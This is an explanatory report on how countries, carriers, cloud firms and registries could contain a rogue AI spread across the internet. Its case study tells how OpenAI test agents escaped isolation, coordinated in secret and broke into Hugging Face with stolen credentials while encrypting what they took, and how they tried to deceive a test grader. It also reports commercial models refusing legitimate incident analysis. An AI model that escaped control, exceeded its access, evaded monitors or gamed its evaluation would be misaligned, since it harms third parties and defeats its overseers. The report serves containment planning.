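# Cross-border coordination to contain an internet-scale AI emergency

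## What containment would require and who would have to act

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control. While it runs only on its developer's own servers, the developer can stop it by shutting them down. Once it has copied itself onto computers in several countries, the task becomes containment, which means stopping it from spreading, communicating or getting more computing power, even if some copies survive. Thousands of separate organisations control the means of doing this, and none of them is in charge of the rest. They include the companies that carry internet traffic, the firms that rent out servers, the bodies that keep the lists of domain names, and the national response teams that act as each country's official contact for cyber incidents.

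Suppose that copies of an AI are running on rented cloud servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, under ordinary-looking accounts, and on compromised office computers and home devices in nine more countries, and are looking for more machines to break into. An engineer at one cloud company notices and can shut down the servers in that company's data centres, but not a competitor's servers or an office computer in Brazil. The AI's developer may be just as limited. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told the Associated Press that an AI that has found hardware elsewhere is out of its developer's reach, and that the people paying for that hardware may not know it is there (Ortutay, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026).

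In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A single order was enough because Anthropic controlled access to the models, whereas nobody has that control over copies on stolen and rented machines.

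No one has yet had to contain an AI on this scale, but AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AIs have already broken out of controlled environments and into other people's systems, and that full escape is hypothetical but may be near.

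People disagree about how near this is, largely because they disagree about what hardware a self-copying AI would need. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay in September that fears of such an AI spreading across borders were unrealistic, because the most capable models need huge data centres and few places in the world could host them. Three weeks later, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic suggesting that small models may not face this limit. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a rough measure of its size) got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2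 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match that by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Both findings can be true, because a model that fits on an off-brand television box may be too weak to do great harm, while a very capable one may need equipment that is easier to locate. However, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of machines that nobody monitors.

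### How traffic moves, and who controls what

The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, which are networks that each have a single operator who decides their routes. The operator may be a university, a bank, a mobile phone company or a cloud provider. These networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A router in one network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. Each neighbour compares the announcement with the ones it already holds and, if the new path is better, adopts it and announces it onward with itself as the next stop. Routes can spread this way without any router having a map of the whole internet.

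Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, a yearly survey of the routing system, counted about 77,900 autonomous systems at the start of 2026. About 11,400 of them carried traffic for others, and the rest were at the edges of the network. By 20 June the total had reached 78,756, according to a weekly routing report posted to a mailing list of RIPE, a forum for network operators. The average route in that report passed through about five autonomous systems. Only about a quarter of the systems belonged to the North American registry region, and nearly two fifths belonged to the region that covers Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia.

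BGP makes it hard to cut an address off from the internet. When a network withdraws a route, each neighbour that was using it picks the best alternative from the other announcements it has stored and announces that instead. The address disappears from a router's table only when no alternative remains. The process that keeps traffic moving after a cable breaks could therefore keep traffic moving to a rogue AI after one carrier stops announcing the route. It is also awkward to check whether a withdrawal has worked. Huston points out that there is no single authoritative view of the routing table, since each router's table depends on where it sits. An operator who sees an address vanish in Tokyo therefore cannot assume that it has vanished in São Paulo.

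A carrier, meaning a company that transports internet traffic for other networks and for the public, can filter or discard whatever passes through its own equipment, but it usually cannot tell which program on a distant server sent the traffic. A cloud provider has a better chance of identifying the program because it owns the machines and holds the customer's account and payment records. A few cloud providers are very large. By Huston's figures, Amazon's main network announced about 155 million addresses at the end of 2025, close to 5 per cent of all those announced in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address formats. Address counts are only a rough guide to how much rented computing one company could switch off, but they suggest that contacting a few companies would be enough to reach a good deal of it.

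Domain registries keep the master lists of names under endings such as .com or .de and can make a name stop working. Five regional internet registries manage blocks of IP addresses and run the root of the certificate system that networks use to check one another's routing announcements. Neither kind of registry carries the traffic, and national response teams (CSIRTs or CERTs) typically own little of the equipment that does. These teams gather reports, warn affected organisations and ask others to act. Whether they can compel anyone depends on national law.

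Private companies control most of the means of cutting a rogue AI off from the internet. Exceptions include state-owned carriers and the US Department of Defense, whose main network announces more IP addresses than Amazon's. But a government trying to contain the AI would mostly have to ask or order companies to act, many of them in other countries and outside its jurisdiction.

### The actions open to each of them

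| Action | Who can take it | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackholing: discarding all traffic to or from chosen addresses | Carriers and other networks | Cuts a known machine off from everyone whose traffic crosses those networks | Paths through networks that have not joined in; copies at unknown addresses |
| Suspending accounts and servers | Cloud providers | Stops the copies that run there and can preserve evidence | Copies under other accounts, at other providers or on privately owned hardware |
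| Revoking credentials | Whoever issued the passwords, keys or certificates | Closes doors that the AI opened with stolen access | Copies that already run on their own and need no login |
| Disabling domain names | Registries, and the registrars that sell names | Breaks any link between copies that depends on a name | Copies that use numeric addresses directly |
| Patching | Software makers write the fix, and owners of machines install it | Stops new break-ins through that flaw | Machines already taken, and every other flaw |

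Most of these actions depend on someone knowing where the copies are, or at least which names and passwords they use. Patching doesn't, because it protects a machine whether or not an attacker has found it. But the machines' owners have to apply the patches, and Ortutay notes that this can take years for schools, hospitals and water systems. Each patch also fixes only the vulnerability it was written for. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fairly small model copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different vulnerability at each hop.

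Disabling domain names may be among the weakest measures on the list, even though a registry can do it centrally. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem". People need names because they cannot remember numerical addresses, but a capable AI could store the addresses and keep operating. The measure is still worth taking, though not relying on, because it would hurt a cruder system that fetches its instructions or its own files from one fixed site.

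Suspending agents and revoking their credentials does more, but only for agents that the operator can control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an "Agent Kill Switch" already sold by MuleSoft, a software company that is part of Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single AI agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs. This helps a business control agents it knows it has, but not a hospital unaware that its server hosts an uninvited copy, or a cloud company whose customer appears to be a small business that pays its bills on time. Zhou and Freeman's household devices are even harder to shut off because there is no central point from which to do it.

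All of these measures can succeed without destroying the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, after which the system may survive in a confined state, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Lifting the measures before neutralisation could let the AI spread again. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. That is speculative, but even a much simpler system could restart by accident when someone switches an infected server back on. Whoever orders a carrier to filter addresses should therefore expect to keep the filter in place for some time and to face complaints from legitimate users.

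Gruetzemacher also grades containment by how much it disrupts. The mildest class stays within a single data centre. The next covers whole cloud regions and parts of the network, and the most severe shuts down power and industrial production, harming perhaps billions of people. The actions in the table belong mostly to the first two classes. Gruetzemacher doubts that many cases would fall between those two, because an AI that has left one data centre has probably spread to more than two or three. If so, the problem would suddenly grow from one that a single company can handle to one that needs dozens, and responders would have little time to work out whom to call.

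Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the middle class of measures works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices by then.

### The response time budget

How much these actions achieve depends on how soon they happen. The response time budget is the total time, T, from the first sign of trouble to effective containment:

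T = recognition + contact + authentication + authorisation + execution

Recognition is the time until someone understands that the signs point to a rogue AI and call for a response. Contact is the time it takes to reach a person at each carrier, cloud provider or registry who can act. Authentication is the time that person needs to verify the request, and authorisation is the time until someone with the right to decide approves it. Execution is the time it takes to make the change and confirm that it worked. Past outages, cyberattacks and exercises provide measurements for all five, but none of these measurements comes from a rogue AI incident.

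The usual descriptions of incident response have no separate steps for contact, authentication and authorisation. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, which closely follow the standard sequence published by NIST, the US standards institute. A company dealing with an intruder on its own network hardly needs the missing steps. OpenAI adopted a procedure for this kind of internal response after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios, when a monitor raises an alarm, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That limit is plausible for staff who control the systems and have standing instructions to act, but it is little guide to how long a carrier in another country would take to act on a stranger's request.

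Recognizing the emergency may be the slowest step in the response, even inside one company. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, which implies that warning signs were present at least that long beforehand. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

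Whether hours matter depends on how fast the copies multiply. If their number doubles every d hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a response that takes T hours from the first sign. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubles every two days, for example, the number of copies grows by 19 per cent during a 12-hour response, which is tolerable, but by a factor of about eleven during a week-long one. With a doubling time of two hours, which nobody has observed but which faster machines might conceivably allow, the number would grow by a factor of 64 in the same 12 hours.

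The total delay also has to be short for nearly every organisation that matters, because each must answer the call and consult its own lawyers. These delays can run in parallel, so the slowest essential participant determines how long the whole response takes. For example, if everyone else acts at once, they might remove nine tenths of the copies, leaving a tenth in countries or companies that have not responded. If the number of copies doubles every two days and the cleared machines are still open to attack, the AI would have as many copies as before in just under a week.

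## Why one government cannot isolate a globally routed network

A government can order carriers and cloud companies on its territory to cut off an address or a customer, and it can sometimes reach their operations abroad. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American carrier Cogent told its Russian customers that it was ending all their services, partly because of economic sanctions. *Cogent cutting links to Russia?* (Hannigan, 2022) quotes a message to a network operators' mailing list in which Aaron Wendel took this to mean that US sanctions applied to Cogent even where it worked through foreign subsidiaries. Wendel's reading is not a legal ruling, and the law of a subsidiary's own country may forbid what the parent's government demands. A foreign network with a foreign owner is even harder for the government to reach, and it can keep carrying the traffic.

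Cogent is one of the Tier 1 networks, the few carriers large enough to reach the whole internet without paying others for transit, but its withdrawal did not take Russia offline. Madory (2022) reported in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* that two large Russian carriers, VEON and Transtelecom, lost their Cogent service within minutes of the deadline on 4 March. The state carrier Rostelecom and the mobile company MegaFon were still using Cogent three days later. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, compared routing tables from 8 February and 8 March and found that Cogent appeared as Rostelecom's link to the outside world more than twice as often on the later date. Although Cogent had already decided to leave and told its customers, it needed more than three days to disconnect some of the largest. Even without Cogent, Rostelecom could have used Vodafone, Telecom Italia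 Sparkle, Lumen or Arelion.

A week later, the London Internet Exchange, where networks meet to swap traffic, cut off MegaFon. LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (2022) follows a set of test paths that had all run through MegaFon's connection in London the day before. At about 16:00 UTC on 11 March, most of them moved to other networks at the same exchange or to exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. About a quarter still went through MegaFon, and the rest reached their destinations through other carriers, including three of its Russian competitors. The destinations' reachability did not change significantly. The test covered only inbound traffic to one set of destinations, but it is a clear example of BGP routing traffic around a lost connection.

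Nobody can list all these backup routes beforehand, because alternatives generally become visible in BGP only once the route in use is gone. A government that ordered its carriers to drop a route would find out afterwards which foreign networks had taken over its traffic.

Such an order can also affect countries it was not aimed at. VEON and Transtelecom sold transit to Central Asia, so Cogent's decision about Russia also affected Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. In 2008 a block that Pakistan meant for its own users leaked abroad.

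### No central switch

Ukraine also appealed to the organisations that come closest to running the internet as a whole. On 28 February 2022 its minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. He asked it to revoke the Russian domain endings, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia. Root servers sit at the top of the domain name system and tell other computers where to look up each ending. He also asked for the certificates that websites under those endings use to prove their identity to be revoked.

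ICANN refused two days later. Olive (2022), in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, explained to ICANN's community leaders that no single actor can shut the internet down and that ICANN cannot take unilateral action against a country. For country-code domains, ICANN mostly validates requests that come from within the country concerned, so a request about .ru would have to come from Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that its mission did not extend to punishment or sanctions, whatever the provocation, as quoted in TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet*. ICANN also had no power over the certificates, which other companies issue, or the root servers, which independent operators maintain, according to the passages of the letter in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian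 Internet Domains* (2022).

Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their internet addresses. RIPE NCC is the regional registry that records who holds which addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. The registry refused on 10 March (RIPE NCC, 2022). Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, replied that it had no mandate to do this and could not act alone, because it had to follow Dutch law and its community's policies. He also thought the measure would probably have no immediate effect on Russian traffic. Network operators consult the registry when they decide how to route traffic, but they make those decisions themselves.

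Both organisations were partly defending their neutrality in a war between states. I expect neutrality would matter less to them if an AI were attacking everybody.

A Dutch court or ministry might be able to compel RIPE NCC to act, where a Ukrainian minister could only ask, but carriers could still route traffic to the addresses. Deleting the registration records could even help the AI because, as RIPE NCC pointed out, operators use them to work out where traffic comes from and whether to block it.

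Root servers do not give a government a better way to isolate the network. Twelve organisations run them from thousands of sites, under 13 shared identities. In their *FAQ*, the operators commit to answering queries from every country and network, and warn that requests to block one "may be politely declined or ignored". In a discussion on the mailing list of NANOG (2024), a forum for North American network operators, two participants agreed that neither ICANN nor Verisign, the American company that maintains the root's master file, had the authority to remove a root operator. One of them added that removal would be technically possible, but set aside the question of a court order. That question matters most in the United States, because its courts have jurisdiction over both organisations.

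### A global shutdown by the United States alone

If any government could shut down the internet by itself, it would probably be the American one. Unlike the measures in the previous section, a shutdown would not require knowing where the copies of the AI were. Vermeer considers it for the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The RAND study covers three ways to shut down the internet: through BGP, through the domain name system, and by physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.

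Using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to shut down the internet would depend on the Tier 1 networks. If all of them withdrew all their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. They could also filter out every route and ignore withdrawals from their neighbours, as happened by accident in 2020, prolonging a major outage. But no official list of Tier 1 networks exists, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based outside the United States. If the US government forced only the American ones to withdraw their routes, it might mainly isolate the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and could reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

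A variant that needs fewer participants exploits BGPsec, a security extension to BGP that relies on the regional registries' certificate system. Someone who could coerce the registries, or steal their keys, could revoke a carrier's certificates, making other networks reject its routes. This works only against networks that use BGPsec, and few do. In a small and unrepresentative survey from 2022, only 15 per cent of respondents had reviewed or tested it. RIPE NCC, one of the five registries, had just refused Ukraine's request.

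Vermeer considers the domain name system an easier target. Nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The American government would have to gain control of all 12 and push the change out to nearly 2,000 copies of the servers. The effect would still be delayed because computers across the internet store the answers they have already received. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, while the operators' *FAQ* gives a storage time of up to two days. An AI whose copies doubled every six hours would multiply 16-fold in one day and 256-fold in two. If it didn't need domain names, the lookup failures would not stop it from spreading.

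Physically disconnecting the network would be the most thorough method, but Vermeer considers it the least feasible. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, though traffic is concentrated at a few sites. According to a 2016 estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would continue over satellites and the large content companies' private links and undersea cables. A full disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement, so the United States could hardly do it alone.

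The damage would be severe in any of these cases because banks, public safety services, traffic control, military functions and the control systems of factories and utilities all rely on the internet. Vermeer does not quantify the harm, which would depend on what failed and for how long. The shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it, and the people trying to eradicate it would have to coordinate without the internet. Cloud companies would struggle to share findings, and software makers would struggle to send out patches.

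Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important, and that governments should plan and coordinate with partners before a crisis. The study's two other options do not change this. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but their effect on shielded data centres is uncertain, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies might do less harm, but they are speculative and could themselves escape control.

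The study leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so it gives no reason to think a single country's action is useless. It does suggest that such action has to be part of a larger effort.

### How many countries have to act

Joint action by many governments can be likely to fail even if each one is fairly reliable. Suppose that 20 jurisdictions must all act, and that each does so in time with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, each jurisdiction would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable, which is a lot to ask of a government facing an emergency it has never seen before.

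In reality, governments' responses would be correlated. Suppose all 20 relied on the same warning, and nine times in ten all of them found it convincing, while otherwise none did. Each would act with a probability of 0.9, as before, but the chance of complete success would be 90 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if their responses were independent. One time in ten, however, no government would act, whereas an average of 18 would act if responses were independent. Correlation can also push the chance of complete success below 12 per cent, for instance if some governments hold back because a rival has moved first.

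Containment depends more on some countries than on others, because some host far more computing power. If the AI needs large data centres, a few governments could reach most of the copies, and the absence of a small country might hardly matter. Many more governments would need to take part if the AI runs on household devices, because the copies would be spread more like the population.

The same applies to the networks that connect the copies. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated Code-Red, a worm, or self-spreading program, that had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in 2001. They used a map of the 11,582 autonomous systems that then made up the internet, and had only some of them filter out the worm's traffic, starting two hours after the outbreak. When three quarters of the networks filtered traffic to and from their own customers, the worm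 could still reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. When the 40 best-connected networks filtered everything that passed through them, it reached less than 5 per cent. The top ten alone were on almost 90 per cent of the paths between infected and vulnerable machines. A few dozen well-chosen carriers can therefore do more to contain a worm than thousands of networks at the edge.

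That is the best argument against despairing over the 12 per cent, but it has limits. Even the top 100 networks, however quickly they reacted, could not be sure of keeping infections below 18 per cent against a worm that probed for new victims ten times as fast. They blocked 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest. Moore and colleagues also assumed that filters could recognise the worm by a fixed pattern in its traffic, but an AI could encrypt or vary what it sends. Responders would then have to block individual addresses, which worked against Code-Red in the simulation only if every network took part and each newly infected machine was on the blocklist within 20 minutes. The simulation's map of the internet also dates from 2001. LACNIC notes that connections increasingly bypass the Tier 1 networks, so the biggest carriers probably cover a smaller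 share of the paths now.

What an incomplete response achieves depends on how quickly the survivors multiply. If responders remove a fraction c of the copies, a fraction 1 − c is left, and it has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c) to get back to where it was. If the survivors double every d hours, that takes

t = d × log2(1/(1 − c)) hours.

If, again as an illustration, the copies of an AI double every six hours and a response removes 99 per cent of them, their number recovers in about 40 hours. Recovery would take about 20 hours if the response removed 90 per cent, and about 60 if it removed 99.9 per cent. If one country hosted 40 per cent of the copies and did nothing, the number would recover in less than eight hours even if every other country cleared all its machines. Six hours is a fast doubling time, however. With the two-day doubling time used as an example in the previous section,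 recovery from a 99 per cent clean-up would take almost two weeks.

The formula assumes that the survivors keep doubling at a constant rate, which may be too pessimistic. In the epidemic model that Moore and colleagues used, growth slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines, and owners who patched their machines during the reprieve would slow it further. But a second attempt might well miss the survivors again, because they would be the copies that the response had failed to find or that were running in countries and companies that had not taken part.

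Partial action can still be enough if responders can keep repeating it. In the example with the six-hour doubling time, a clean-up that removes 99 per cent of the copies will shrink their number if responders repeat it more often than every 40 hours. If each clean-up removes only 90 per cent, they would have to repeat it more often than every 20 hours. Each time, they would need to find the new copies and get the same companies to act again.

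## Recognising that separate incidents are one event

Coordination can't start until somebody realises that the separate incidents involve the same AI. A hospital would see a strange login, a cloud company would see a new customer using a lot of computing power, and a university would see one of its servers probing other people's servers. Each might deal with its own problem competently and close the case. The AI's developer has the best chance of connecting the cases, but it may not know that its model is involved.

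In July 2026, separate incidents turned out to be one event, and the companies concerned have published enough dates to show how long recognition took. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of their safeguards switched off. It had meant to isolate the agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) from one another and from the internet. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in an internal software server, then used leaked passwords and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

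The agents kept running on OpenAI's own computers and did not copy themselves across several countries, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event | How those involved understood it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that stopping the run is not required |
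| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software server | Staff rebuild the server, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face sees an intruder and cuts off its access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An autonomous AI agent did it, but nobody knows which model |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
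| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the test runs | The trouble seems to be internal |
| 20 July | Both companies find that they hold the same stolen credentials | The two incidents are one |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement | |
| 23 July | Staff report all work with the model family shut down | |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved version of the model | |

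### Nine days against 13 hours

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They had administrator access to several groups of the company's servers in under 13 hours, but about nine days passed before anyone knew whose agents they were.

The incidents were linked nine days after the first command on the victim's system. But the response time budget starts at the first sign of trouble, and the alert on 27 June came 23 days before the incidents were linked. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, around 26 May. Counting from then would make the delay about 55 days. If the agents had been copying themselves and their number had doubled every two days, it would have grown about 23-fold in nine days and almost 2,900-fold in 23.

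Hugging Face didn't need to know who was attacking to defend itself. The last recorded action in the intrusion came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 46 hours after the first command. The company may have been a little lucky, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish.

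But when a victim shuts out an unknown attacker, the source of the attack stays active. OpenAI kept running tests of the same kind for six more days, and on 19 July agents in those tests broke deep into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### What delayed the link

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly worked out that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the software server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. I suspect that tracing the activity to a test made it look less alarming, since the test was designed to have agents break into things. On 5 July, staff found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. They fixed the flaws they knew about, reported one to the server's maker and resumed testing two days later. The agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC on 8 July.

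OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not understand its significance. The May observation, the June alert and the July outage had reached different people, so the evidence was scattered within one company, as it would be across dozens of companies in an international emergency.

At Hugging Face, the tools connected several suspicious signals over a weekend, but nobody rated the finding serious enough to wake the response team in time, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*. The company's engineers, in an account excerpted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describe about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which achieved nothing and hid the few that worked.

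The attack also did not appear to come from OpenAI. The agents worked from a server that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and passed their instructions through ordinary public websites, using more than a hundred disposable addresses. They encrypted what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encryption.

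Hugging Face also lost some time to other companies' safety measures. It first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, ran it on its own machines, and did in hours work that would usually take days.

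When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered two possibilities, both of which assumed a human attacker. Either someone had jailbroken a commercial model, or someone was using an unrestricted open one. On 20 July, the day the companies linked the incidents, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an unnamed "AI agent framework".

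### What made it possible

The two companies were in contact on 17 July, three days before they realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim, so it had no reason to compare evidence about an attacker.

The link to the break-in at Hugging Face came after an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says the attack that triggered the alert played no part in that break-in. If the agents had not attacked their own developer that day, finding the link might have taken much longer.

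OpenAI's responders traced the agents' activity to an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files that included login credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's software server.

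Security staff call such traces indicators of compromise. They include addresses, file names, accounts and passwords that show where an intruder has been. OpenAI had known since 16 or 17 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and knew that its own agents had recently misbehaved in a hacking test, but a general description of the attack was not enough to link the two. Matching passwords settled the question within a day, because two unrelated attackers are unlikely to have the same ones.

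Hugging Face's public notice contained no indicators that other companies could look up in their own logs. If Hugging Face already had the server name by then, sending it to OpenAI could have saved up to four days. Companies can reasonably withhold such details from the public, because publishing them can tip off an attacker or accuse an innocent company whose server was hijacked. A private query would have avoided most of these risks.

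Private queries don't scale well, though. If 50 victims compared notes in pairs, they would need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 comparisons, but sending their indicators to one trusted place would take only 50 reports. Either method needs indicators that match, and an AI that used fresh accounts and passwords for every victim would leave much less to match. OpenAI's agents were not that careful. They did try to deceive the test's automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers.

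An attack on many countries would be easier to notice in one respect, because many more people would be looking. Security teams have also now seen an AI developer's own agents do this, so they are more likely to ask the developer. Still, two cooperative companies with good logs and direct contact are a favourable case. I would not expect strangers in different countries to make a first link between their incidents much faster without some preparation.

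### From recognition to shutdown

OpenAI did not yet know about the connection to Hugging Face when it began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. The agents took less than half that time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

On 20 July the company blocked the test and reduced the research environment's external access. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found the last stray checkpoint on 29 July, nine days after the incidents were linked. Most of the danger had presumably passed by then, but nine days is a long time for an organisation that owned every machine involved and needed nobody's permission.

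OpenAI's new 30-minute rule requires staff to pause flagged activity unless they can rule out a real problem. Expanded monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and on definitions of which behaviours require escalation and who may decide to stop a run. Those behaviours include unauthorised coordination between agents.

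Under this rule, the June responders would have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the alert was real. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets. (This assumes that OpenAI applies the 30-minute rule, which it describes in connection with its new monitors, to the conventional security tool that raised both alerts.) Hugging Face made a similar change and now pages a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week.

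These rules speed up recognition inside each company. OpenAI's new protocol also assigns responsibility for notifying affected outsiders "where appropriate", which is vaguer than the 30 minutes. On 28 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four services and that it would notify the services' owners, Forlini reports.

### Other cases, and who checked

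Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It disclosed these cases between 30 July and 9 September, and UK government testers reported a separate one. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. According to *The Indian Express*, Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

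All of these disclosures came after OpenAI's; Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes this for Anthropic and Meta. The Hugging Face case may have prompted other developers to recheck their logs, or it may have made them more willing to disclose incidents. Either way, a company's disclosure date is a poor guide to when it noticed an incident, and the Hugging Face case remains the better measurement.

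That measurement rests mostly on the two companies' own accounts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but OpenAI's investigation of the incident and its planned changes were outside their remit. They did not check OpenAI's report, including its claim about how early its current monitors would have caught the agents. The main dates are still fairly reliable, because OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on them and OpenAI's version is embarrassing to the company.

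A victim that has only its own logs can misjudge what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Only the developer has a record of that reasoning, which is a good reason to bring developers into an investigation early, including those that don't know they are involved.

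### What governments and response teams did

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. Forlini could not establish whether or when the FBI was told, and the bureau declined to comment. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Thailand's national response team passed on Hugging Face's disclosure on 21 July, five days after the company published it, in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI.

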